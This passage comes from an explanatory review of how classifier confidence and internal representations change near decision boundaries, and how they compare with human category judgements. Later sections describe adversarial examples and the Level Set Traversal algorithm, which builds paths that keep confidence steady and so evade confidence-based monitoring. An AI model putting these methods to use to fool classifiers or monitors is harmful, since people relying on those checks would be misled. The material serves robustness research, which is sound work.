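The last row is possible because the effect of a movement on the final layer's output depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and the gap between the two logits is 3 times the first number. Raising the first number by 1 changes the gap by 3. Raising the second by 1 moves the representation just as far but leaves the gap, and therefore the confidence, unchanged. Such movements are one reason to hope that representations could reveal trouble before confidence does.

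### Why training stretches the space near a boundary

People can tell apart two speech sounds from different categories more easily than two from the same category, even when the physical difference is equal. Psychologists call this categorical perception. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) explains why training should produce the same pattern in artificial networks.

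They use Fisher information, which measures how well noisy activations reveal a small movement along a path. For a single unit with an average response of f(x) at position x and noise of constant variance v, it is

F(x) = f′(x)² / v

where f′ is the slope of the response. A move of length δ shifts the average response by δ × √F standard deviations of the noise. With F = 100, a move of 0.1 shifts it by one standard deviation, but with F = 4 the same move shifts it by only 0.2.

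The category has a Fisher information too. If p(x) is the probability that an input at position x belongs to the first of two categories, it is

F_cat(x) = p′(x)² / (p(x) × (1 − p(x)))

This quantity is large where a small move along the path changes the probabilities a lot. For the gentle two-class curve used earlier to explain jumps, with k = 6, it is 9 in the middle of the path and 1.6 at either end.

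Most classifiers learn by minimising a training loss called cross-entropy. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that minimising its average means making the activations as informative as possible about the category. For wide networks with little noise, that information is approximately

I(category; activations) = I(category; x) − ½ ∫ (F_cat(x) / F_code(x)) × P(x) dx

Here, I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. F_code is the Fisher information of the activations, and P(x) is how common each position is. The integral gives the information lost to noise, which is larger when the activations are insensitive at positions where the category changes quickly.

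Suppose a path has two equally common stretches, one near the boundary with F_cat = 9 and one far from it with F_cat = 1, and that F_code can total only 20 across them. If F_code is 10 on each stretch, the ratios F_cat/F_code are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1. Changing F_code to 15 near the boundary and 5 far from it reduces the sum to 0.8, the lowest possible. Noise deep inside a category does little harm because the inputs it confuses have the same label.

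The peak in F_cat is exactly at the boundary only if the log-odds of the two categories change at a constant rate. Otherwise it is usually a little to one side. In one of the paper's examples, two bell curves have centres 2 units apart and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. The peak is about 0.1 units from the boundary, on the side of the broader category. The peak can be much further away if one category is far more varied than the other.

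### From a handwritten 4 to a 9

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the prediction on a small network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. To turn a 4 gradually into a 9, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them. They moved in small steps from the code of the 4 to the code of the 9, producing 31 images that all looked roughly like digits. They added noise to the last hidden layer and calculated its Fisher information at each step, averaging over ten training runs.

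After training, the Fisher information was highest where the predicted digit changed from 4 to 9. On a second path, from a 1 to a 7, the responses of individual units were also steepest around the transition. A network with four hidden layers gave similar results.

Fisher information is difficult to calculate in large networks, so the researchers also tried a simpler measure, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the activations for neighbouring images. Apart from a scale factor, the two curves were almost identical. This supports using neighbour distances in networks where Fisher information can't be calculated directly, although the researchers tested only noise that was independent across units.

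Two paths between digits can't show how general the pattern is. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal report that their earlier experiments, which included convolutional networks and pictures of cats and dogs, also agree with the theory. If they are right, it is normal for a well-trained classifier's internal representation to change quickly near a decision boundary. This may make confidence change more abruptly there, since a larger change in the representation can shift the logits further.

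### Does the stretching always mark a meaningful category?

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for the same effect in six language models reading the numbers from 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences. Cacioli measured the cosine distance between the activations for every pair of numbers and compared two predictions. The first was that distance depends only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second added a fixed amount whenever one number had a single digit and the other had two.

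The table shows how much the extra amount improved the rank correlation with the measured distances. Its last column shows whether the model placed the boundary near 10 when asked whether a number had one digit or two. Cacioli repeated the test around 100, where numbers gain a third digit, and around 22°C, which served as a boundary between "cold" and "hot".

| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at hot/cold | Could report the boundary at 10 |
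|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | −0.062 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | −0.038 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | −0.027 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | −0.009 | Yes, at 11 or 12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | −0.039 | No |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | −0.069 | Not testable |

All six models separated numbers with different digit counts more than the difference in value would suggest. The step from 9 to 10 moved the representation 1.4 to 2.3 times as far as an average step elsewhere, while steps around 15 showed no such increase. None of the models showed the effect between cold and hot. Cacioli concludes that a change in the input's format is enough to cause the effect, even when a model can't report the category. In four of the models, 10 also takes one more token (a chunk of text) than 9. The two Llama models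 use one token for each number and still show the effect, so it doesn't require a change in token count.

The temperature result is harder to interpret. People disagree about where "hot" begins, so a blurred boundary could hide a real effect. Language models are also trained to predict the next token, not to sort temperatures into two classes, so the result doesn't contradict Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory. It does show that a representation may change a lot because of an input feature unrelated to the category a user cares about.

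The stretching may also have little influence on the answer. Cacioli pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations along the direction that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5, the push changed the difference between the logits of the two answers by 0.621. At layer 16, where the stretching was much stronger, the change was only 0.018. Pushes in random directions also had less effect at layer 16 (0.002, compared with 0.009 at layer 5), so some of the drop may come from the strength of the push. The drop along the category direction was much larger, but Cacioli tried this on only one model.

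### Flat regions with sharp edges

A language model is also a classifier, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its input can't change smoothly, because there is no word halfway between "very" and "in". Researchers have therefore gradually changed the activations inside the network instead.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an early activation of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in random directions. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial random activation, the output began to change immediately. They also reported that the output began to change sooner when they rotated a real activation toward another real one, but Heimersheim later became less confident in that finding.

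Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the activations A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer, at the last token. They then gave the rest of the network a series of blends,

A + α(B − A)

with 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activations moved from their starting point. For two sentences about a house that ended in "was very" and "was in", the output stayed nearly flat, jumped, and became flat again. For two sentences that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions, and suggest that the "mist" and "dust" prompts lie in the same one.

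The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Untrained models gave almost straight lines, while training and larger size both made the jumps steeper. The typical steepest slope of the individual curves also increased, so the median curve didn't become steeper merely because the jumps in different pairs moved closer to the same value of α. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

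Janiak and colleagues measured the activations before softmax, so softmax can't be responsible for these flat stretches. The final activations in these language models stayed almost still and then moved suddenly, whereas in the steep two-class example with k = 60, the logits moved at a constant rate and only the probabilities were flat.

### Stable regions are much larger than linear regions

In each linear region of a ReLU network, a single formula gives the logits. That formula can be steep, so the label may change inside the region. A stable region is one where the output is nearly constant, and it can contain many linear regions with different formulas.

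Janiak and colleagues compared the sizes of stable regions and linear regions by counting how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between one prompt and another. Like ReLUs, these gates behave differently for positive and negative inputs, but they switch more smoothly. Hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign, while the output typically made one jump. This suggests that a stable region spans a great many linear ones, although the comparison is indirect because nobody measured the volume of either kind of region.

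Stable regions and linear regions are still related. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, followed blended activations through GPT-2 Large and measured how many neurons changed sign per unit of distance. The number rose at the edge of a stable region, so the boundaries of linear regions seem to be closer together there. The layers were also most sensitive to their inputs at the edge. They compare this to Zavatone-Veth et al. (2023), who found that trained classifiers magnify the space around their decision boundaries.

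The flat stretches became flatter and the edge sharper with each layer. To find the cause, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced the outputs of one type of component with their average over the whole path. This removed the flat stretches when they did it to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, but made little difference when they did it to the attention blocks, which pass information between tokens. They tested only one model, but a plausible explanation is that each MLP pulls the activations slightly towards one end of the path or the other, and the effect accumulates.

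In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported flat stretches in six more language models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated early activations towards chosen directions and recorded the angle needed to change later activations by a set amount. Some directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

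The researchers found that the models were more sensitive to a single concept than to a mixture of two. They described the edge of the flat region by

(u / a)^p + (v / b)^p = 1

where u and v are the movements along the two directions, and a and b are the movements needed to reach the edge along each direction alone. If p = 2, mixtures have no disadvantage. For concept directions, p was about 2.3. With a = b, this means that an even mixture must move about 5% further than a single concept to reach the edge. Random directions gave a p of about 2. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six models, so the edge of a stable region isn't equally far away in every direction.

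### Crossing other classes between two pictures of the same digit

An input can also leave its class and return to it as it changes. *Neural Expansion*, a 2026 paper, follows straight lines from training images to test images with the same label. At each point on a line, every pixel is a weighted average of the corresponding pixels in the two images. The table shows how often the predicted class stayed the same all the way to the test image.

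| Network and images | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 46.8% | 88.9% |
| Convolutional network, digits | 35.6% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional network, clothing | 32.3% | 88.5% |

Most lines stayed within one class after training, but about 4% to 12% did not. On some lines between two pictures of a 6, the predicted digit changed several times. Each line ends at a test image that the network assigns to the original class, so any line that starts in that class and leaves it must return.

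*Neural Expansion* reports labels, but we can infer limits on confidence from them. When one class overtakes another, their probabilities are equal, so confidence can't be above 0.5. A line between two images that leaves a class and returns to it must pass through at least two such points. If confidence is high at both ends, it must fall and rise again along the line, even though both end images show the same digit. This is direct evidence that confidence can reverse between two members of the same class, which comparisons of separate groups of images couldn't show.

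However, averaging pixels produces images that look like double exposures. The image halfway between two differently slanted 6s shows both faintly and may not look like any normal digit. Some of the extra classes on the straight lines may therefore come from unnatural images, and a 6 that changed its slant smoothly might pass through fewer extra classes. The autoencoder path from 4 to 9 mostly avoids such unnatural images.

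The paper also proves that longer stretches of unchanged prediction reduce a classifier's error, under a "no-re-entry" assumption that a line never returns to its original class after leaving it. The lines that do return violate this assumption for those pairs of images, although it could still hold if each test image were paired with a more suitable training image. The researchers acknowledge that the result generally fails without the assumption.

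They also tested whether the regions around the unbroken lines were narrow. At five points along each line, they moved in 20 random directions at right angles to it until the label changed. The typical distance to a label change was 1.39 times the length of the line for digits and 1.01 times for clothing. The regions are therefore wide in most directions, but 20 random directions could easily miss the few in which the classifier is most sensitive.

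### Could representations give an earlier warning?

In the stable-region experiments, the early activations move steadily while the output hardly changes, so someone monitoring them would see movement well before the output jumps. But the researchers produced that movement themselves, and the distance moved doesn't show how close the edge of the stable region is. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that, on one measure of change in the output, sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. An alarm based on distance alone could therefore go off far too early in one direction and too late in another.

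A monitor could look for a peak in sensitivity instead. But on the path from 4 to 9, the peak came at about the same place as the label change, so it would give little or no warning. In the example with two bell curves, the peak comes slightly before the boundary for an input leaving the broader category and slightly after it for an input entering that category. Early layers may give a little more warning, because in GPT-2 Large the peak covered a wider part of the path in early layers than in late ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim didn't measure how much more, and their path consisted of artificial activations.

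Such an alarm would also respond to harmless changes. Cacioli's results suggest it might go off between 9 and 10 but not between cold and hot. It would go off when the classifier correctly changed its label from duck to rabbit, because sensitivity rises near a boundary whether or not the new label is right. It would also miss an unfamiliar object that the network represented in the same way as a familiar one.

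A monitor could detect an approaching label change from the logits alone, without looking at any hidden layer. On the steep path with k = 60, confidence is still 0.998 at t = 0.4, a tenth of the path before the label changes, but the logit margin has already fallen from 30 to 6. An alarm based on hidden-layer representations would need to do better than the margin to justify the extra work.

To test that, a researcher would choose both alarm thresholds in advance, using ordinary variation in the input. The researcher would then test new paths and count the false alarms and the steps between each correct alarm and the first wrong answer. The experiments described here measured where representations change, but didn't set alarm thresholds or measure how much notice an alarm would give.

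## Does confidence change where people see the category change?

Sensitivity inside a network tends to peak near the network's decision boundary, but people may see the category change somewhere else. If a classifier switches from "duck" to "rabbit" while people still see a duck, its confidence dips and recovers too early, and for part of the path it is confident in an answer that most people would reject. To compare the two boundaries, researchers have to measure people's judgements along the same path.

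### Psychometric curves

Psychologists measure such boundaries with a psychometric curve. They show people images from different positions on a path, ask "duck or rabbit?" each time, and plot the share of "rabbit" answers against the position α. The share usually rises in an S-shape, which a common formula describes as

P(rabbit | α) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

The midpoint α₀ is where the two answers are equally common, so it marks the semantic boundary. β sets how sharply the answers change, and the slope at the midpoint is (1 − 2λ)β / 4. λ accounts for accidental wrong answers. With λ = 0.02, even a perfectly clear duck gets 2% "rabbit" answers.

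When λ is zero, this is the two-class softmax formula used earlier to explain jumps, with β in place of k. The same curve can therefore describe both people's answers and a classifier's probabilities. With a slope of 6, the share of "rabbit" answers rises from 25% to 75% over about 9% of the path, compared with 6% for a slope of 9.

Pooling people's answers can hide abrupt switches, just as averaging confidence can hide jumps. Fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging the midpoints and slopes avoids this problem.

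### Where eight classifiers switch from duck to rabbit

Researchers compared people and networks on gradually changing images before today's image generators existed. *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary* (Vlaar, 2021) found that networks with the same accuracy on ordinary digits behaved differently on generated digits partway between two classes. More accurate networks also gave more similar predictions across repeated training runs on the digits that people found difficult.

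Hu and colleagues' duck-rabbit images allow a more exact comparison. The researchers set the share of "rabbit" in the blended code to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. For each share, they made ten images at each of six guidance scales, which control how strongly the code steers the generator. Nineteen people each saw every image for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit".

The classifiers choose among the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include two kinds of duck and three kinds of rabbit or hare. For each image, Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the duck categories and those of the rabbit and hare categories, then divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. They used the result as the chance of a "rabbit" answer and drew one random answer per image. They did this 19 times to create one simulated participant for each human participant.

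On average, the answers of both people and classifiers moved smoothly from duck to rabbit, with few reversals. The table shows the boundaries and slopes at three of the six guidance scales.

| Guidance scale | Boundary, people | Boundary, ResNet-50 | Boundary, AlexNet | Slope, people | Slope, ResNet-50 | Slope, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.494 | 0.400 | 0.362 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
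| 7.5 | 0.480 | 0.419 | 0.418 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 0.485 | 0.436 | 0.464 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 3.9 |

All eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people at every guidance scale, and all except AlexNet also switched more sharply. At a guidance scale of 7.5 and a rabbit share of 0.45, the fitted curves imply that people would answer "rabbit" about 32% of the time, while ResNet-50 would give "rabbit" a probability of about 73%. A vision transformer and a network modelled on the brain's visual system showed much the same pattern, so the shift doesn't seem to be specific to one type of architecture.

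Trouble recognising generated animals can't explain the shift. When Hu and colleagues generated images from the pure phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit", seven classifiers labelled all 120 images correctly and AlexNet missed one. The researchers leave open whether the shift comes from how the classifiers were trained or from the generated images.

The boundaries of people and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.05 to 0.09, less than the 0.1 between mixing levels, so their exact positions depend on the fitted curves. The slopes are even less certain. Most of their published 95% intervals lie entirely below the estimates they belong to, which suggests a problem with how the intervals were calculated. Most classifiers' slopes are probably still higher than people's, because at the higher guidance scales their intervals also lie above the one for people.

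A second experiment, with elephants and rabbits, only partly supports the findings. Most classifiers still leaned towards "rabbit", but less strongly, and AlexNet leaned towards "elephant". At the highest guidance scale, five of the eight classifiers switched less sharply than people. The size and even the direction of the mismatch between classifiers and people therefore depend on the two categories.

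These probabilities also show only which animal the classifier favours, not how confident it is. If a classifier gave rabbits an average probability of 0.02, ducks 0.01 and "teapot" nearly all the rest, its rabbit probability in this experiment would be 0.67. Its confidence could therefore be low throughout the middle of the path.

### What the midpoint of a path can stand for

Setting the generator to a blend of 0.5 does not guarantee an image that half of people see as a duck and half as a rabbit. In the duck-rabbit experiment, people's boundary lay between 0.469 and 0.494, depending on the guidance scale, so a classifier that switched at exactly 0.5 would not have matched them perfectly. The comparison is still valid because people and classifiers judged the same images.

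Even when two pictures are simply averaged, people may not see the 50/50 blend as an even mixture. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) studied a training method that blends two photographs pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. The study asked 70 people to pick, from eleven blends of a pair of CIFAR-10 photographs, the one that others would most likely see as an even mixture. For a typical pair, the average choice was close to 50/50. But for 101 of the 249 pairs, the average choice was at least 15 percentage points away from 50/50 in at least one version of the task, and for nine pairs this happened in every version.

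Another 81 people were told which two categories a blend contained and estimated the proportions. Their estimates also followed an S-shape, changing fastest near the middle, where people were least confident. Yet people judged one 50/50 blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird on average, and one 50/50 blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. The midpoint is therefore a fair guess at people's average boundary across many pairs of pictures, but a poor guess for any single pair.

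Software testers face a similar problem when they use generated images to look for faults near a classifier's boundary. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, mixed the generator's codes for two classes and searched for the smallest amount of mixing that changed the classifier's label. A program removed images that failed similarity and confidence tests, and people checked whether the rest plausibly showed their intended class. With the generator's ordinary settings, these people accepted 44% of the digits and 52% of the CIFAR-10 images, but 92% of the clothing.

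The researchers could improve these rates by moving each code w towards the generator's average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Smaller values of ψ give more typical but less varied pictures. With ψ = 0.6, people accepted 80% of the digits. Each percentage appears to be based on only 25 images, so small differences between settings mean little. Even so, a tester who counted every label change as a fault would have included many digits that people didn't recognise as valid.

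### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

A slightly misplaced boundary matters only for inputs close to it, and ordinary mistakes seem to cluster there. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial problem whose true boundary they knew. When training data were practically unlimited, most mistakes on ordinary test images fell near that boundary, on images that also looked difficult to people. But adversarial examples existed almost everywhere. Testing inputs along a path between two categories could therefore miss large disagreements that a deliberate search would find.

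In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the image. The researchers wanted to know whether classifiers trained this way also have category boundaries in the same places as people.

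For each image they chose two classifiers and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched the latent space of the generator BigGAN for an image x that minimised

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities given by the two classifiers, and A and B are the categories. The sum is close to zero only if the first classifier is nearly certain of A and the second is nearly certain of B. Working through the generator kept the images object-like. Earlier searches that changed pixels directly had often produced images in which people saw nothing at all when both classifiers were robust.

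The researchers made 1,008 such images from eight categories. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each image. They chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Whose answers | Images | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
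| Each of the four classifiers | Made with two of the other classifiers | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

The first row is close to chance in large part because of the study's design. The two classifiers in each pair always give opposite answers, so each person must agree with one of them. If eight of ten people see a lion, the classifier that answers "lion" scores 80% on that image and the other scores 20%. Each pair therefore averages 50%, as do all four classifiers together.

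The design can produce scores far from 50%, however. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with as much variation as they had found among real people. That classifier scored about 86%, while the others would have scored well below half. In the real data, the most uneven split within any pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

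The four classifiers scored only 45.3% to 54.5% even on images where all ten people agreed, so the low scores weren't simply due to ambiguous images either. When people marked an answer as certain, the majority of the other people chose the same answer about 93% of the time, while the classifiers again scored close to 50%.

The 17 additional classifiers give a fairer estimate of how often classifiers in general disagree with people, because they weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another. More accurate or more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. The gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images came from a search for disagreement between robust classifiers, and the 17 are robust too.

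In the study's most extreme images, the classifiers gave their own category an average probability of 0.99, counting only the two candidate categories. High confidence therefore didn't mean that people would agree. On a measure that gives more weight to confident answers, the two convolutional networks weakly matched people, but the two transformers showed no clear match.

### Are classifiers unsure where people disagree?

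People disagree about images near the boundary on a generated path, and they also disagree about some ordinary photographs. A useful confidence score should probably be lower on those photographs. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested this on two image collections. In FER+, up to ten people labelled each face with one of eight expressions. In CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

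They measured disagreement by the normalised entropy of the votes:

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ_i p_i log p_i

where K is the number of classes and p_i is the share of votes for class i. H is zero for a unanimous vote and one if the votes are spread evenly over all classes. With the eight expressions of FER+, a nine-to-one vote gives 0.16 and an eight-to-two vote gives 0.24.

Singh and Pakrashi found that eight networks tended to be less confident on pictures that people disagreed about more, but the relationship was modest, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. They also counted how often people and networks were unanimous.

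| People | Eight networks | FER+ | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| Divided | Unanimous | 33.5% | 50.4% |
| Unanimous | Divided | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Divided | Divided | 38.5% | 13.9% |

The 50.4% figure overstates the problem, because 51 people are much less likely than eight networks to all agree. If each person had a 1% chance of pressing the wrong button, about 40% of clear pictures would still get at least one wrong vote. The average entropy on CIFAR-10H was 0.075, about what two dissenters in 51 would produce, and most of the pictures people disagreed on had lower entropy than that.

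FER+ provides better evidence. Each picture has at most ten votes, and the average entropy of the votes was 0.247, about that of an eight-to-two split. A high confidence threshold removed only some of the disputed faces. Among pictures where the networks' average confidence was above 0.95, the average entropy of the votes was still 0.156, about that of a nine-to-one split. A system that referred only low-confidence faces to a person would therefore decide many disputed ones without human review.

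Some of the images that make networks unsure also make people unsure. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, generated nearly 20,000 images of digits by steering an image generator towards networks' decision boundaries. For some images, one network gave two digits equal probability, and for others, two networks disagreed. When 246 people labelled the images, their answers were clearly divided on more than half of them. For roughly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

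Even so, a standard network's uncertainty hardly predicted which of these digits people would disagree about most. For a VGG network, the rank correlation between its entropy and the entropy of people's answers was 0.08. Selecting images near a boundary may have lowered this figure, since it leaves out most of the easy cases. After further training on a mixture of ordinary digits and people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on images held back for testing, and accuracy on ordinary digits did not fall. The network could therefore represent this kind of uncertainty, but its original training had done little to encourage it.

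### When the picture changes but confidence does not

A classifier's output can also stay the same even when people see a different object. Researchers call this excessive invariance. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm, Level Set Traversal, that constructs paths of inputs along which this happens. A level set is a set of inputs to which the classifier gives the same confidence.

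Suppose the starting picture is a goose and the target is a Scottish terrier. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the difference Δx between the target and the current picture.
2. Calculate the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the pixels alters the classifier's loss for "goose" fastest.
3. Remove from Δx the part that lies along g, and take a small step in the remaining direction: η × (Δx − g × (Δx · g) / ‖g‖²), where η sets the step size.
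4. Make a tiny adjustment that raises the confidence in "goose", to correct any loss caused by the curvature of the level set.
5. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below its starting value.

In two dimensions, if the target lies in the direction (3, 4) and only the first coordinate affects confidence, the third step leaves (0, 4), so half of the coordinates can't be used to reach the target. But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and at any point only one direction in that space changes the confidence, to a first approximation. With that direction removed, the picture can still move almost straight towards the terrier.

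For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final pictures were nearly indistinguishable from their targets, with a typical difference per pixel value of 0.8% of the full range. The network still labelled them as the starting class with high confidence. The straight lines from the starting pictures to the final ones also stayed within that class, with an average confidence of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the starting pictures. On this path, a person's answer would change from "goose" to "terrier", but a monitor recording the network's confidence would show almost no change.

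The final picture resembles an ordinary adversarial example, since it is a terrier with small changes that make the network classify it as a goose, but the path to it is different. When Balasubramanian and colleagues drew straight lines from real pictures of a class to standard adversarial examples labelled as that class, confidence in the class fell to nearly zero on the way and then recovered. A monitor could detect that dip, but the paths from Level Set Traversal don't have one.

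Adversarial training did not remove these blind spots. For a robust ResNet-50, confidence along the lines averaged 0.93, although the final pictures differed more from their targets and sometimes contained faint traces of the starting object. Across the triangles between a starting picture and two final ones, confidence averaged 0.83 for the robust network and 0.56 for the ordinary one, so the robust network was insensitive over a wider area. A robust version of DeiT, a vision transformer, did better in that its final pictures kept more visible traces of the starting object.

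One reason is that robust training requires the same answer for every image within a fixed pixel distance of the original, even though people may see a different category in some of those images. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues on a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness for 87% of images. Changes within the guaranteed distance reduced its agreement with people to 60%, because the guarantee held even when a change turned one digit into another.

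Level Set Traversal needs access to the classifier's gradients and makes changes that no camera would produce by chance, so it can't show how often excessive invariance occurs in normal use. But it does show that steady confidence doesn't prove a picture's content has stayed the same.

### Should a classifier copy people's boundaries?

Vlaar asked what a network should do when more than one label fits an image. One argument for matching people's judgments is that words such as "duck" get their meaning from how people use them. No measurement can show that a picture halfway between a duck and a rabbit is really a duck. If 60% of people see a duck, 0.6 is a sensible probability, and a classifier that reports 0.99 hides a disagreement that its users might want to know about. This matters most when cases are sent to a person only if the classifier's confidence is low.

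But people's boundaries also depend on the person and the viewing conditions. Wei and colleagues trained a separate version of a network for each of 246 participants. For 241 of them, this version predicted the participant's answers better than one trained on the whole group, so there was no single human boundary to copy. People may place the boundary differently after seeing an image for half a second on a phone than after looking carefully at a large screen.

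The main argument against matching confidence to people's votes is that many pictures have a correct label however people vote. Some people mistake a deer for a horse in CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, but the animal was one or the other. Of the 5,044 pictures on which people were divided and all eight networks agreed, the networks mislabeled only eight. The networks' high confidence on these 5,044 pictures was justified, and lowering it to match the votes would have made them underconfident.

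Singh and Pakrashi reply that nobody knows the right answer when a system is in use, so confidence that ignores human doubt can still do harm. That is a good reason to test confidence beforehand, but the test should depend on what the label means. If a biopsy will eventually show whether a mole is cancerous, confidence should match the rate of correct diagnoses, even where doctors looking at the photograph disagree. In FER+, the only evidence for the right label for a facial expression is the raters' votes, so it is better for confidence to match how those votes split.

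## How far can a deliberately chosen small change move confidence?

Someone who knows a classifier can choose the change to its input that affects its output most, whereas fog thickens in the same way regardless of the classifier. If the change is slight and makes the classifier err, the altered picture is called an adversarial example. People often can't see any difference between it and the original.

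### Why the direction of a change matters

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that the lead of the original class over its rival is a weighted sum of these values, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the lead by only 0.00004. The effect of changing all the values by 1/255 depends on the signs of the changes:

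- If every change has the sign that lowers the lead, the effects add up to 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9.
- If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical movement is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 0.015.

With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95. After the random change, the confidence is still 0.95. The aligned change lowers the lead to −2.9, so the classifier gives the rival class a probability of 0.95. The aligned change moves the lead 388 times as far as the random one, although both alter every pixel value by the same amount.

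This is why random noise of the same size usually does little. To move the lead by 5.9 in a typical case, the noise would have to change each value by 388/255, about one and a half times the full range from black to white. The ratio of the noise needed to the deliberate change is the square root of the number of values, so it is smaller for small pictures, such as 28 for a 28 × 28 greyscale digit.

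For a small enough change to the input, a real network's logits behave almost like weighted sums of the pixel values. The slope of the lead with respect to each pixel value then acts as that pixel's weight.

### Confidence on the way to an adversarial example

Adding the aligned change a little at a time moves the picture in a straight line from the original to its adversarial version. The table shows the effect on the two-class example.

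| Share of the change added | Lead of original class | Original-class probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 75% | −1.4 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 100% | −2.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Confidence falls and then recovers as the change is applied, although a person would see the same picture throughout. It has to dip wherever the label changes, as it does on the lines between two pictures of a 6. A system that receives only the finished picture cannot detect this dip.

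None of the studies discussed here measured confidence along this line in a real network. The nearest result comes from *Calibration Attacks*, in which Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) plotted calibration error against the largest permitted change in pixel values. The error rose steeply at first and then levelled off. They searched for a new alteration at each size and required the label to stay the same, so their curve doesn't follow one picture towards a wrong answer.

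Studies of adversarial examples disagree about whether confidence ends up high or low. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP on 16 datasets with changes of at most 1/255. On most of them, accuracy fell while confidence rose, with the probabilities more concentrated on one class. By contrast, the few misclassified images shown in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) had much higher uncertainty than the originals. That study measured uncertainty by how much the predictions varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. The aim of the alteration may also matter, because one that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the old and new labels nearly tied.

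### Changing the confidence but keeping the label

Someone can also alter a picture to change the confidence but not the label. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can affect calibration on ImageNet, using two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The table gives the ECE in percentage points when no pixel value may change by more than 2/255.

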